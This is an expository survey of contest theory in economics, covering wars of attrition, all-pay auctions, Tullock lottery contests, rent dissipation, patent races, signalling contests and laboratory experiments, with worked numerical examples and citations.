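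This result also explains why a small chance of a stubborn rival has the same effect. If the rival has probability z of never leaving, a firm pays for its entire planned wait with at least that probability, just as it would pay for preparation. Betto and Thomas show that the two models are mathematically the same when the preparation cost is z/(1 − z) times the cost of waiting.

They say that as preparation becomes cheap, the equilibrium approaches the mixed-strategy equilibrium of the classic war of attrition. For two equal firms, this is the familiar symmetric equilibrium. With values of 100 and 50, however, their conditions imply that the weaker firm leaves at once with probability 91 percent when preparation costs 1 percent as much as waiting, and 99 percent when it costs 0.01 percent as much. The limit in the unequal case is therefore immediate concession, as Myatt also found.

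### Private information

If each firm knows only its own value, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution, the two payment rules again produce the same expected total, by the revenue equivalence theorem. For example, if both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, a firm with value v spends v²/200 in the all-pay auction.

| Value of the licence to the firm | Spends in the all-pay auction | Longest wait in the war of attrition | Average payment in the war of attrition |
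|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 140 | 40.5 |

The two firms spend a combined 33.3 on average under either rule. Firms plan to spend more in the war of attrition, but the winner pays only as much as the loser was prepared to pay.

This equality fails when the firms' information is correlated, as when both have seen similar forecasts of demand for the imported good. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, study affiliated information, roughly meaning that a high estimate by one firm makes high estimates by the others more likely. They prove that expected total spending is then at least as high in the war of attrition as in the all-pay auction. The difference may be small. In one of their examples, pairs of firms that both value the prize near the maximum are twice as likely as pairs in which either value is near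 zero. If the maximum is 100, expected total spending is 39.0 in the war of attrition, 38.0 in the all-pay auction and 37.3 in an ordinary ascending auction.

The reason is that high-value firms gain less in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction. A high-value firm can always imitate a lower-value one, so it must expect to gain at least as much as it would by imitating. In the all-pay auction, a plan to spend 30 costs 30 whichever firm adopts it. In the war of attrition, a plan to stay for up to 30 days costs less if the rival leaves early. A high-value firm expects its rival to have a high value too, and therefore to stay longer, so the same plan costs it more than it would cost a low-value firm. This makes imitation less attractive and so reduces the high-value firm's gain.

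In another example, where the value of the prize depends on both firms' information, Krishna and Morgan find that each firm's expected gain from the war of attrition is zero, whereas an ordinary auction would always give firms a positive expected gain.

Their ranking requires that firms with better news plan to go further, which fails if the correlation is too strong. They illustrate this with an example by Robert Weber, in which the two firms' values are either both below 50 or both above it. A firm with a value of 49 knows it will almost certainly win, whereas a firm with 51 knows its rival's value is almost certainly higher. The firm with 51 therefore bids close to nothing, and the firm with 49 bids a lot. The usual methods cannot find the equilibrium in such cases, and the firm with the higher value may lose.

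### The lottery formula inside a war of attrition

In Tullock's contest, the rule for choosing the winner includes luck. In a war of attrition, the firm that stays longer always wins, but the firms choose their leaving times at random. If each firm draws its time from an exponential distribution, the firms' chances of winning still follow Tullock's formula.

Suppose that the two firms' planned waits have means of m₁ and m₂ days. The first firm then leaves at a rate of 1/m₁ a day and the second at a rate of 1/m₂. Whenever a firm leaves, the chance that it is the second one is its share of the combined rate, so the first firm wins with probability

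(1/m₂) / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂) = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂).

This is the lottery formula, with each firm's average planned wait in place of its effort. If one firm plans to wait 60 days on average and the other 40, the first wins 60 percent of the time.

The costs are different, however. Both firms pay only until the first one leaves, which takes m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) days on average. With means of 60 and 40 that is 24 days, so each firm pays 24. In a lottery contest with efforts of 60 and 40, they would pay 60 and 40. The first firm's expected payoff in the war of attrition is

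m₁(V − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

The first firm's best response depends on the sign of V − m₂. If the rival's average wait is below V, the first firm always gains by planning to stay longer. If it is above V, the first firm should leave at once. If it is exactly V, every plan gives the first firm zero. There are therefore only two kinds of equilibrium. In the symmetric one, each firm's average wait is V. In the other, one firm concedes immediately and the other plans to wait V or longer on average.

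Both equilibria remain equilibria when firms can choose other kinds of plan, because every plan has an expected payoff of zero against a rival whose waiting time is exponential with mean V. Allowing these plans also adds equilibria in which one firm may concede at the start.

In a lottery contest, a moderate effort is usually the best response, because each extra unit of effort costs 1 but adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. In a war of attrition, each extra unit of planned waiting also adds less to the chance of winning, but its expected cost falls at the same rate, because the rival is increasingly likely to have left already.

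When the values are unequal and neither firm concedes at the start, each firm's average wait equals its rival's value. The stronger firm therefore wins with probability v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which is the weaker firm's chance in the lottery contest. The expected total cost is

2v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂),

exactly twice the total in the lottery contest. Vartiainen obtains the same exponential plans and the same total without assuming an exponential form at the start. For values of 100 and 50, the models compare as follows:

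| Contest | Stronger firm's chance of winning | Expected total | Stronger firm's payoff | Weaker firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 67% | 33.3 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| All-pay auction | 75% | 37.5 | 50 | 0 |
| War of attrition, neither firm concedes at the start | 33% | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| War of attrition, weaker firm concedes at once | 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When the lottery formula fits the results of many wars of attrition, the firm with the larger "effort" in the formula is the one that plans to wait longer. In the equilibrium without concession, this firm has the *lower* value, so an economist who saw the formula fit could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which firm values the prize more.

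### Four combinations of rules

The remaining combination is a lottery in which both firms pay the loser's effort. If the firms choose x₁ and x₂, the first firm's expected payoff is

[x₁(V − x₂) − x₂x₁] / (x₁ + x₂) = x₁(V − 2x₂) / (x₁ + x₂).

Substituting m = 2x turns this into the payoff for the war of attrition with exponential plans. The two games are therefore the same if one unit of effort in the lottery represents two days of average planned waiting. This is the closest connection between Tullock's contest and the war of attrition, but it requires changing Tullock's payment rule and considering only exponential plans.

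In the symmetric equilibrium of this lottery, each firm chooses an effort of 50. Both firms pay this regardless of who wins, so they spend 100 in total. The table shows expected total spending by two equal firms on a prize of 100 under each combination.

| | Each firm pays its own effort | Both firms pay the loser's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning equals share of effort | 50 (lottery contest) | 100 |
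| Largest effort wins | 100 (all-pay auction) | 100 (war of attrition) |

Changing either rule of the lottery contest alone doubles total spending. The firms then expect to gain nothing, and they would stay out if they expected to lose money, so changing the other rule too doesn't increase spending further.

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, provide a general formula for two-player lotteries in which the winner's and loser's payoffs depend linearly on both efforts. If the winner pays a share s of its own effort and 1 − s of the loser's, their formula gives

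effort of each = V / (2 + 2s), and total spending = V / (1 + s).

Total spending thus rises as s falls, from 50 at s = 1 to 66.7 at s = 0.5 and 90.9 at s = 0.1. But when the largest effort wins, equal firms spend 100 at every s.

The formula also gives the correct effort of 50 at s = 0, but Chowdhury and Sheremeta's proof does not cover that case. They require the winner's own effort to cost the winner something, and their expression for the best response divides by that cost. At s = 0 the cost is zero, and a firm no longer has a single best response to every level of rival effort. If the rival's effort is below 50, the firm wants to raise its own without limit. If the rival's effort is above 50, the firm wants to drop out, and at exactly 50 it is indifferent among all effort levels. Concession is then also an equilibrium, in which one firm makes no effort and the other is ready to make an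 effort of 50 or more.

This lottery also shows why the odds are reversed. With values of 100 and 50, the stronger firm chooses an effort of 25 and the weaker firm 50, so the stronger firm wins only a third of the time, and expected total spending is 66.7. Both figures match the war of attrition. The reversal occurs because a firm's own effort costs it nothing when it wins, so only its rival's effort can make it indifferent between effort levels. Keeping a strong firm indifferent takes a larger effort than keeping a weak one indifferent, so the weaker firm chooses the larger effort. This holds even though the largest effort does not always win the lottery.

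The firms pay the loser's effort. This is also the smaller effort when the largest effort wins, but in a lottery the firm that makes the smaller effort sometimes wins. The distinction matters because, if both firms always paid the smaller effort, the firm with the larger effort could raise it further without paying more, and only equilibria with complete concession would remain.

Real contests sometimes have payment rules between those in the table. Chowdhury and Sheremeta mention defence procurement, where several companies build prototypes and the government shares the cost with the winner only. Suppose two companies compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and the government refunds half of the winner's outlay. Each company then spends 40 instead of 25. The government pays 20 of the total and the companies pay 60, which is 10 more than they would pay without the refund.

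They also describe a model by Stergios Skaperdas and Li Gan in which two entrepreneurs compete with borrowed money and the loser goes bankrupt without repaying. Each borrows and spends 33.3, so together they use up resources worth 66.7. They pay only 33.3 of this, because the loser's lender bears the rest. Anyone who estimates dissipation only from what the contestants pay would miss half of it.

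### Races for the first success

A race also involves random times, but the first firm to finish wins. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), firms invest in research at the start, and a larger investment makes a discovery more likely at each moment. If a firm that invests x makes discoveries at a rate proportional to xʳ, its chance of discovering first equals its share of the combined rate, which is Tullock's formula with decisiveness r. Each firm also pays for its investment whether it wins or loses, as in Tullock's model. Cryptocurrency mining is a similar race, in which computing power determines the rate of success.

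Two games are strategically equivalent if players have the same choices and incentives in both, perhaps after relabelling efforts. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identifies conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are equivalent to Tullock's contest. Results about one then apply to the other, so an economist can use the formula for total effort in a lottery contest to predict research spending.

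One condition concerns the interest rate, because a prize that arrives later is worth less today. Suppose that two firms each invest enough to make 0.5 discoveries a year on average. Without interest, each has an even chance of 100, worth 50. With interest at 5 percent a year, that chance is worth

100 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.05) = 47.6.

The interest rate enters the formula like extra lottery tickets that nobody owns. The race is exactly a lottery contest only if the interest rate is zero, but it is nearly a lottery contest if discoveries come quickly.

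When firms pay also matters. Suppose that firms pay for research month by month until one of them succeeds, and the monthly rate of discovery is k times monthly spending. Spending twice as fast halves the expected length of the race, so the expected total cost is always 1/k, and each firm's expected share of it equals its chance of winning. A firm with a winning chance of p therefore expects a net gain of p(V − 1/k), where V is the value of the prize. If V is greater than 1/k, each firm gains by spending faster, whatever its rival spends, so Tullock's equilibrium no longer exists even though his rule still determines each firm's chance of winning.

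The war of attrition fails to match Tullock's contest for similar reasons. In a race, the firm whose random event comes first wins, whereas in a war of attrition that firm loses. This difference alone would not prevent a match, since effort could be measured by average waits instead of rates. But the first departure also stops both firms' costs, so each firm's cost depends on how long the other planned to stay. As a result, a firm's best response in the lottery contest is a definite, moderate effort, whereas in the war of attrition the firm prefers maximum effort, prefers none or is indifferent between all levels, so relabelling effort cannot turn one contest into the other.

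Relabelling does connect other contests. In *When is a contest "additive"?*, Giebe and Gürtler (2026) characterise the contests that are equivalent to Lazear and Rosen's standard tournament, in which performance is the sum of effort and skill. For example, a contest in which performance is effort times skill is equivalent, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

### What commitment and observation change

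The payment rule depends partly on whether firms can watch each other. If a firm can see its rival leave and can then stop paying immediately, its costs end when the rival's do. If it can't see its rival, it has to carry out its whole plan, and the same contest becomes an all-pay auction. A long-term contract that the firm can't cancel has the same effect.

If two firms both know all the values and costs, watching each other does not by itself change their plans. During the fight, each firm learns only that its rival has not left yet, and a plan to leave on day 80 already takes that possibility into account.

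Commitment matters more if one firm can bind itself publicly before the other chooses. In the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, the first firm commits to an amount of spending. In the war of attrition, it signs a contract to stay for up to a certain number of days unless its rival leaves sooner. With values of 100 and 50, expected total spending is as follows:

| Contest | Both choose at the same time | Stronger firm commits first | Weaker firm commits first |
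|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 33.3 | 50 | 25 |
| All-pay auction | 37.5 | 50 | Close to 0 |
| War of attrition | 66.7 if neither concedes at the start | 0 | 0 |

In the all-pay auction, the stronger firm has to spend 50 to keep the weaker one out. This leaves it a gain of 50, no more than it would expect without committing. The weaker firm would have to spend 100 to keep the stronger one out, so it gives up, and the stronger firm wins with a tiny effort.

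In the war of attrition, a firm that commits to staying long enough spends nothing if its rival believes the commitment, because the rival leaves at once. The stronger firm has to commit to more than 50 days, and the weaker firm to more than 100. Whichever firm makes such a commitment first gets the licence.

The results of moving first are less one-sided in the lottery contest. If the firms are equal, neither gains from moving first, since both still choose 25. With values of 100 and 50, the stronger firm commits to 50 if it moves first, which is just enough to keep the weaker one out, and gains 50 instead of 44.4. If the weaker firm moves first, it commits to only 6.25, and the stronger firm responds with 18.75. The weaker firm then gains 6.25 instead of 5.6, and the stronger firm gains 56.25. Both firms would therefore prefer the weaker one to commit first, whereas in a war of attrition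 each firm wants to be first.

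## How much of the prize is spent: the rent-dissipation results

When two equal firms compete for a licence worth 100, together they spend 50 in the lottery contest and an average of 100 in both the all-pay auction and the symmetric war of attrition. Posner assumed that rivals would always spend the full 100, which is true only under particular conditions, and concluded that public regulation probably creates larger social costs than private monopoly does.

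### What Posner's argument requires

Suppose firms compete for a licence worth 100, each campaign costs 10, and every campaign has the same chance of success. With five firms, each pays 10 for an expected prize of 20, so more firms join. Entry stops at ten firms, when the expected prize falls to 10 and total spending reaches 100, the full value of the licence. This reasoning assumes free entry, constant costs, risk neutrality and a prize of fixed size.

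Free entry guarantees only that the last firm to join expects to gain nothing. If one of the ten firms already has an office in the capital and can run its campaign for 4, it expects to gain 6, and total spending is 94. Rogerson (1979), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation: A Game Theoretic Analysis*, shows that part of the rent survives when firms have different fixed costs. It can also survive when a government reassigns a franchise periodically and the current holder has an advantage at the next hearing.

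One firm with a large advantage can keep most of the prize however many rivals it has. Suppose firms compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and one firm gets ten tickets for each unit of effort while all the others get one. A formula in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) implies that total spending approaches 19 as the number of ordinary firms grows. The favoured firm spends 9, wins 90 percent of the time and has an expected net gain of 81. This happens only if the advantage is rare, because many firms with the same advantage would drive out the ordinary ones and together spend almost 100.

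Costs may also rise faster than effort, as when doubling a firm's lobbying quadruples its cost. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, note that if cost is effort raised to the power γ, n equal firms in a lottery contest spend a fraction (n − 1)/(γn) of the prize. When γ is 2, as in this example, two firms together spend 25 percent of the prize, and the total approaches 50 percent as the number of firms grows. Each firm lobbies until its last hour is worth just what it costs, but its earlier hours cost less, and the firm keeps the difference.

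Risk aversion has a similar effect. If two firms value a 50 percent chance of 100 the same as a certain 38, whatever their wealth, each spends 23.1 in a lottery contest for 100, instead of the 25 a risk-neutral firm would spend. As more such firms enter, total spending approaches 63, not 100, because each values a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 at 0.063 instead of 0.1. If the firms instead divide an import quota in proportion to their spending, they face no risk and the effect disappears.

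Finally, effort in the contest may change the value of the prize. Suppose a licence is originally worth 100. If firms' advertising also attracts customers, each unit of effort might add 0.2 to the licence's value. In a lottery contest with free entry, total spending and the licence's final value then both approach 125. If each unit of effort instead reduces the value by 0.25, both approach 80. The firms use up the whole prize in either case, but a prediction of spending based only on the original value would be wrong.

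### Can rivals spend more than the prize on average?

Tullock argued that total spending might exceed the value of the prize. At r = 3, the first-order condition implies that two firms competing for a licence worth 100 each spend 75, so each expects to lose 25. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, quote his later comments on such results. Tullock wrote that he had "astonished" himself, and that a leading journal had rejected his paper because a competitive market could not possibly behave this way. When MBA students in an experiment with r = 3 did not overspend on average, he concluded that they did "not understand the game".

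But spending 75 is not a best response, because a firm can avoid the loss by staying out. Baye and colleagues explain that the solution passes the usual second-order test, but that test compares it only with nearby amounts.

Both firms staying out is not an equilibrium either, because one of them could then win with a tiny effort. Some economists responded by changing the game, for example by letting the number of entrants adjust until they broke even, or letting the politician choose a lower r. In the original game, the firms randomise their effort.

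A short argument rules out expected overspending in any equilibrium, including those with mixed strategies. A firm that spends nothing cannot lose money, so every firm's expected payoff must be at least zero. If all the firms value the prize at V and one of them always wins it, their expected payoffs add up to

V − expected total spending.

This sum cannot be negative, so expected total spending cannot exceed V. The argument works for any number of firms and any contest success function.

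The argument requires that a contestant can avoid any loss by spending nothing, which is not true of a lawsuit whose loser must pay part of the winner's costs. It also assumes that contestants calculate correctly and care only about their own gains.

If the firms value the prize differently, the same addition shows that their expected total spending cannot exceed the prize's average value to the winner. In the war of attrition between firms with values of 100 and 50, where neither concedes at the start, expected total spending is 66.7. The dissipation rate is 0.67 if one divides by the stronger firm's value and 1.33 if one divides by the weaker firm's, so a rate above 1 may reflect only the choice of denominator. The stronger firm wins a third of the time, so the average value to the winner is also 66.7, and the rate on that measure is exactly 1.

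### Overspending in a particular contest

In the all-pay auction between two equal firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, so their total spending averages 100 but exceeds it half the time. Baye and colleagues show that this probability falls towards 0.44 as the number of contestants grows. With many contestants, most spend almost nothing, and occasional contests with very high spending keep the average total at 100.

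In the symmetric war of attrition, each firm pays 1 a day, so their combined spending passes 100 if the fight lasts more than 50 days. The two firms together leave at a rate of 2 percent a day, so the probability that the fight lasts that long is e^(−0.02 × 50) = e^(−1), or about 0.37.

Ewerhart calculated that in Tullock's contest, the probability that the firms together spend more than the prize is worth approaches 1 as r falls towards 2. At r = 2 itself, however, both firms spend exactly 50, so the total equals the prize. When r is slightly higher, each firm almost always spends a little more than 50 and occasionally spends much less. Total spending is therefore slightly above 100 in nearly every contest, and the rare contests with much lower spending bring the average back to 100. The table uses Ewerhart's numerical solutions for r above 2.

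| Contest between two equal firms for a prize of 100 | Chance that total spending exceeds 100 | Average total when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 0% | Does not occur |
| Tullock contest, r = 2.5 | 79% | 111 |
| Tullock contest, r = 3 | 63% | 120 |
| Tullock contest, r = 4 | 42% | 134 |
| All-pay auction | 50% | 133 |
| Symmetric war of attrition | 37% | 200 |

Expected total spending is 100 in every row except the first. Among the other five, overspending is least common in the war of attrition, but it is by far the largest when it happens, because once spending has reached 100, it will rise by another 100 on average. Frequent overspending is also weak evidence of miscalculation, because at r = 2.5, firms that calculate perfectly spend more than the prize is worth in about four contests out of five.

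### Entry costs and the number of rivals

Cornes and Hartley ask why some lottery contests have few participants. If it is because entry is expensive, the cost of entry should count as part of the spending, even though a contest with few participants appears less wasteful than one with many.

In their model, firms decide in turn whether to pay an entry fee, and those that pay it then compete. Suppose four equal firms compete in a lottery contest for a licence worth 100. They spend a total of 75 on the contest, and each gains 6.25 before deducting the fee, so the fee cannot be more than 6.25. It must be more than 4, or a fifth firm would have entered. The four fees therefore add between 16 and 25, which brings total spending to between 91 and 100. If the fee is just under 25, only two firms enter, but together they still spend almost the full value of the prize.

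When the cost of effort rises steeply, entry fees also absorb what firms would otherwise keep. A lottery contest in which doubling effort quadruples its cost is equivalent to a Tullock contest with r = 0.5. The table compares this contest with the ordinary lottery contest.

| Entry fee | r | Firms that enter | Spending on the contest | Total entry fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 66.7 | 30 | 96.7 |
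| 2 | 1 | 7 | 85.7 | 14 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 31 | 96.8 | 3.1 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 500 | 49.9 | 50 | 99.9 |

At r = 1, total fees become a negligible share of the prize as the fee per entrant falls. At r = 0.5, the number of entrants rises as fast as the fee falls, so total fees stay at about half the prize, and counting only lobbying would wrongly suggest that half the rent had survived. Cornes and Hartley prove that total spending, including fees, approaches the full prize in both cases, which supports Posner's conclusion for equal, risk-neutral firms even when costs are not constant.

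Inequality between firms also matters less. It reduces total spending when only two firms compete in a lottery contest. But if there are many potential entrants of each type and the entry fee is small, enough strong firms enter to keep the weak ones out, so the firms that compete are equally strong.

The results differ if firms cannot see who else has entered. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) studies contests with a minimum outlay in which each firm decides whether to apply and how much to spend without observing the others. If the contest is decisive enough, firms choose at random whether to apply. Suppose an application costs at least 50 and nobody gets the licence if nobody applies.

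| Firms | r | Chance that each applies | Spending of each applicant | Expected total | Chance that nobody applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 80% | 60 | 96 | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 66.7 | 88.9 | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 53% | 56.2 | 89.8 | 10% |

Here, adding a rival or making effort more effective reduces expected spending, because each firm applies less often. Expected spending and the expected value of an unclaimed licence, which Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call a "lost treasure", always add up to 100.

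### Choosing in sequence

Contestants may also see what earlier ones have spent. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies lottery contests between equal players who each choose an effort once, some of them after learning the total so far. Revealing this total raises overall spending when there are three or more players but makes no difference when there are two.

The usual way to solve such a game is to find the last player's best response, then the second-to-last player's, and so on, but the formulas soon become unmanageable. Hinnosaar instead starts from the final total and works out what earlier players must have spent for later ones to bring it to that level. Measure effort as a fraction of the prize and let X be the final total. In a three-player contest, the last player will bring the total to X only if the first two have spent X² between them. The second player will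 bring it to X² only if the first has spent X²(2X − 1). The first player's own first-order condition then gives

6X² − 6X + 1 = 0.

The larger solution is 0.789. The smaller one is impossible, because the second and third players would spend at least 0.5 between them even if the first spent nothing. For a prize of 100, the results are:

| Three equal firms | Efforts | Total | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
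| All choose at once | 22.2 each | 66.7 | 11.1 each |
| Each sees the earlier efforts | 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 | 78.9 | 9.6, 7.0 and 4.5 |

Early players spend more to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than the early players add. If a player could reduce the total by spending more, doing so would always be profitable, so the player would already have done it. The first player does better than the other two, but would still have preferred a contest in which nobody could see what anyone else had spent.

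The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five players who choose in sequence spend more than 24 who choose simultaneously, and 14 in sequence spend more than 16,000 simultaneously. So players in a lottery contest can spend almost the whole value of the prize with far fewer rivals than the simultaneous version requires. The general result depends on the players being equal. Between two unequal firms, total spending falls if the weaker one commits first.

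### Contests made of several battles

In many contests, a series of battles determines the winner, and everyone learns the result of each battle before the next begins. Examples include presidential primaries and patent disputes that go through several courts. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, ask whether two equal contestants in such a contest can together spend as much as the prize is worth.

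Suppose that two firms compete in a series of battles, each a lottery contest, and that the first to win two gets a licence worth 100. If each wins one of the first two battles, each spends 25 on the third and expects a net gain of 25. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 if it wins and expects 25 if it loses, so winning is worth 75 to the leader. Winning is worth only 25 to the other firm, which gets nothing if it loses. Together, the firms spend about 18.8 on the second battle, and the leader wins it three times in four.

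Working back again, winning the first battle is worth 65.6 to each firm, and together they spend 32.8 on it. They spend 18.8 on the second battle and 50 on the third, which they reach a quarter of the time, so expected total spending is 32.8 + 18.8 + 12.5 = 64.1. This is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle, but less than the 75 they would spend if all three battles took place at the same time. Spending is lower when the battles take place in sequence because an early win discourages the loser and allows the winner to relax.

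Deng and colleagues prove that the firms can never use up the whole prize if the contest can end after a finite number of battles. In a lottery battle, the firm with more at stake expects to keep at least a quarter of that stake. If the shortest possible contest has L battles, total spending on a prize of 100 is always below

100 × (1 − (1/4)ᴸ).

This limit approaches 100 as the shortest contest gets longer, but actual spending may not approach 100. The table shows expected total spending under three rules for ending the contest.

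| K | First to win K battles | First to lead by K battles | First to win K battles in a row | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 68.4 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 78.2 | 98.4 |

Under the first two rules, only the number of wins matters, not their order. Deng and colleagues call such contests exchangeable. A firm can therefore build a lead so large that its rival practically gives up, even with many battles left. They prove that total spending in these two contests stays below 100 by a fixed margin, however large K is. When a firm has to win K battles in a row, a single loss wipes out its lead, so the firm that is behind keeps trying, and total spending approaches 100 as K grows.

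More generally, total spending approaches the whole prize if and only if leads are almost certain to be temporary. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each firm has at least a 99 percent chance of reaching, at some point, a position from which it expects to gain no more than 1. At the start, each firm can expect to gain at most about 1 from the cases in which this happens and another 1 from the cases in which it does not. The two firms together can therefore expect to gain at most 4, so they must spend at least 96.

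Deng and colleagues suggest that changes in technology can make leads temporary. In one of their models, the current leader has a large advantage, but occasionally a shock forces it to defend its position. Kodak led in film photography until digital cameras changed what customers wanted, and Nokia led in mobile phones until smartphones appeared. If firms expect many such shocks, both the leader and the trailing firm have a reason to keep investing. These examples illustrate the mechanism, but they do not show how much of the prize the firms spent.

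The limit on spending also depends on luck playing a large part in each battle. The proof covers Tullock battles with r no greater than 1. An all-pay auction is over after one battle, and two equal firms still spend the full 100 on average.

### Signalling contests

In a signalling contest, people exert effort to show a quality others cannot observe directly. Frankel and Kartik consider job candidates who know their own ability and choose how well to do in an exam. More able candidates need less effort to reach a given score. In equilibrium, they score higher, so the employer can infer each candidate's ability and hires the most able.

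Suppose the job is worth 100 to each of N candidates, whose abilities are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A candidate with ability θ wins if all the others are less able, which has probability θᴺ⁻¹. To score a, this candidate must put in effort worth D(a)/θ, where D measures the difficulty of the exam and can be any increasing function of the score.

A candidate could study slightly harder and pass for someone slightly more able. In equilibrium, the extra cost must equal the gain in expected prize, so as ability rises, the difficulty D of the chosen score must rise at the rate

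100(N − 1)θᴺ⁻¹.

A candidate with no ability chooses a score of zero. Adding up the increases from there gives D = 100(N − 1)θᴺ / N. Dividing by θ gives the candidate's cost:

cost = [(N − 1)/N] × 100θᴺ⁻¹.

The last part of this expression is the candidate's expected prize. Every candidate therefore spends the same fraction, (N − 1)/N, of their expected prize. This fraction is also the dissipation rate in a lottery contest with constant costs. With two candidates, someone with ability 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of getting the job and spends 30.

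The shape of D has no effect on spending. If the exam becomes harder, candidates choose lower scores but spend as much as before, because scores only have to rank the candidates and a harder exam leaves the ranking unchanged. In a lottery contest, steeper costs do reduce spending. If cost is the square of effort, a firm that doubles its spending raises its effort by only 41 percent, so extra spending does less to improve its chances.

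The fraction of the expected prize that candidates spend depends on how much the cost of a given score falls as ability rises. Frankel and Kartik derive the general fraction β/(β + σ), where β is the percentage by which the expected prize rises when ability rises by 1 percent, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given score falls. In the example, β is N − 1 and σ is 1. If the cost were inversely proportional to the cube of ability, σ would be 3, and able candidates would spend a smaller fraction of the expected prize to separate themselves from the rest.

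| Contestants | Signalling, σ = 1 | Signalling, σ = 3 | Lottery contest, constant costs | Lottery contest, quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 57% | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 49.5% |

As the number of candidates grows, the fraction of the prize spent approaches 100 percent in a signalling contest whatever σ is, but it never exceeds 50 percent in the lottery contest with quadratic costs. This contrast assumes that entry is free. Cornes and Hartley's result implies that if there were a small entry fee, the fees would use up the other half of the prize in the lottery contest.

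Awarding more prizes lowers the fraction of the prizes' value that candidates spend, because an able candidate has less to gain from standing out. But for any fixed number of prizes, Frankel and Kartik prove that equal candidates together spend almost the full value of the prizes once there are enough candidates, even though each one's expected spending shrinks towards zero.

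## What people do in contest experiments

In most laboratory tests of Tullock's contest, people spend more than the equilibrium amount, but in wars of attrition they spend about that amount or less. The participants are usually students, who receive tokens and choose how many to spend trying to win a prize. They repeat this for several rounds, and the experimenters then exchange the tokens for cash.

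### Tullock contests

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published the first contest experiment in 1989. People competed in pairs for $8 and changed opponents each round. Sheremeta (2014) reports in *Behavior in Contests* that each person spent an average of $2.24 in a lottery contest, 12 percent more than the equilibrium amount of $2. At r = 3, they spent $3.34. Millner and Pratt had used the first-order condition to predict $6, so people seemed to spend little more than half the equilibrium amount. Shogren and Baik (1991) objected in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* that $6 was not an equilibrium, though they wrongly believed that none existed. Baye and colleagues later found a mixed equilibrium in which each person spends almost $4 on average, so people in the experiment spent about a sixth less than the equilibrium amount.

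Shogren and Baik also ran their own lottery contest. They gave people a table of the expected payoff from every combination of choices, and spending matched the equilibrium. However, each pair stayed together for 32 rounds, which may have helped them keep their spending down. Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) raised this objection in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*. They gave 66 students in Amsterdam a similar table but a randomly drawn opponent in each of 30 rounds. The prize was 13 points, or about $0.39. The students spent an average of 5.05 points each, compared with an equilibrium of 3, and still spent 4.5 in the last ten rounds.

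In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (2014), Lim, Matros and Turocy placed 156 students in groups of two, four or nine for ten rounds. In each round, every student could spend up to $12 competing for a $10 prize, and one randomly chosen round counted for payment. In equilibrium, people spend less when they have more rivals. But these students spent an average of $3.00 to $3.31 each across the three group sizes, so groups of nine spent an average total of $29.35 on the $10 prize.

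| Experiment | Contest | People | Rounds | Dissipation rate in equilibrium | Actual dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and Pratt | Lottery | 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Millner and Pratt | Tullock, r = 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84 |
| Potters and colleagues | Lottery | 2 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Potters and colleagues | All-pay auction | 2 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lim and colleagues | Lottery | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
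| Lim and colleagues | Lottery | 4 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Lim and colleagues | Lottery | 9 | 10 | 0.89 | 2.94 |

In 30 contest experiments that Sheremeta surveyed, people spent a median of 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount. Two firms that overspent by this much in a lottery contest for a licence worth 100 would spend 86 in total instead of 50. But Vogt, Weimann and Yang (2002), in *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment*, found that people learned to play the efficient outcome in an open-ended version of the game. Restraint therefore seems possible when people can respond to each other's spending, as they often can in lobbying.

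### All-pay auctions

Potters and colleagues also had 50 students compete in pairs in an all-pay auction for the same 13 points. They spent 5.96 points each on average, close to the equilibrium amount of 6. Total spending exceeded the value of the prize in 38 percent of contests, almost exactly as often as predicted. But only 7 of the 50 students chose amounts in a pattern consistent with randomising with equal probabilities, as the theory requires.

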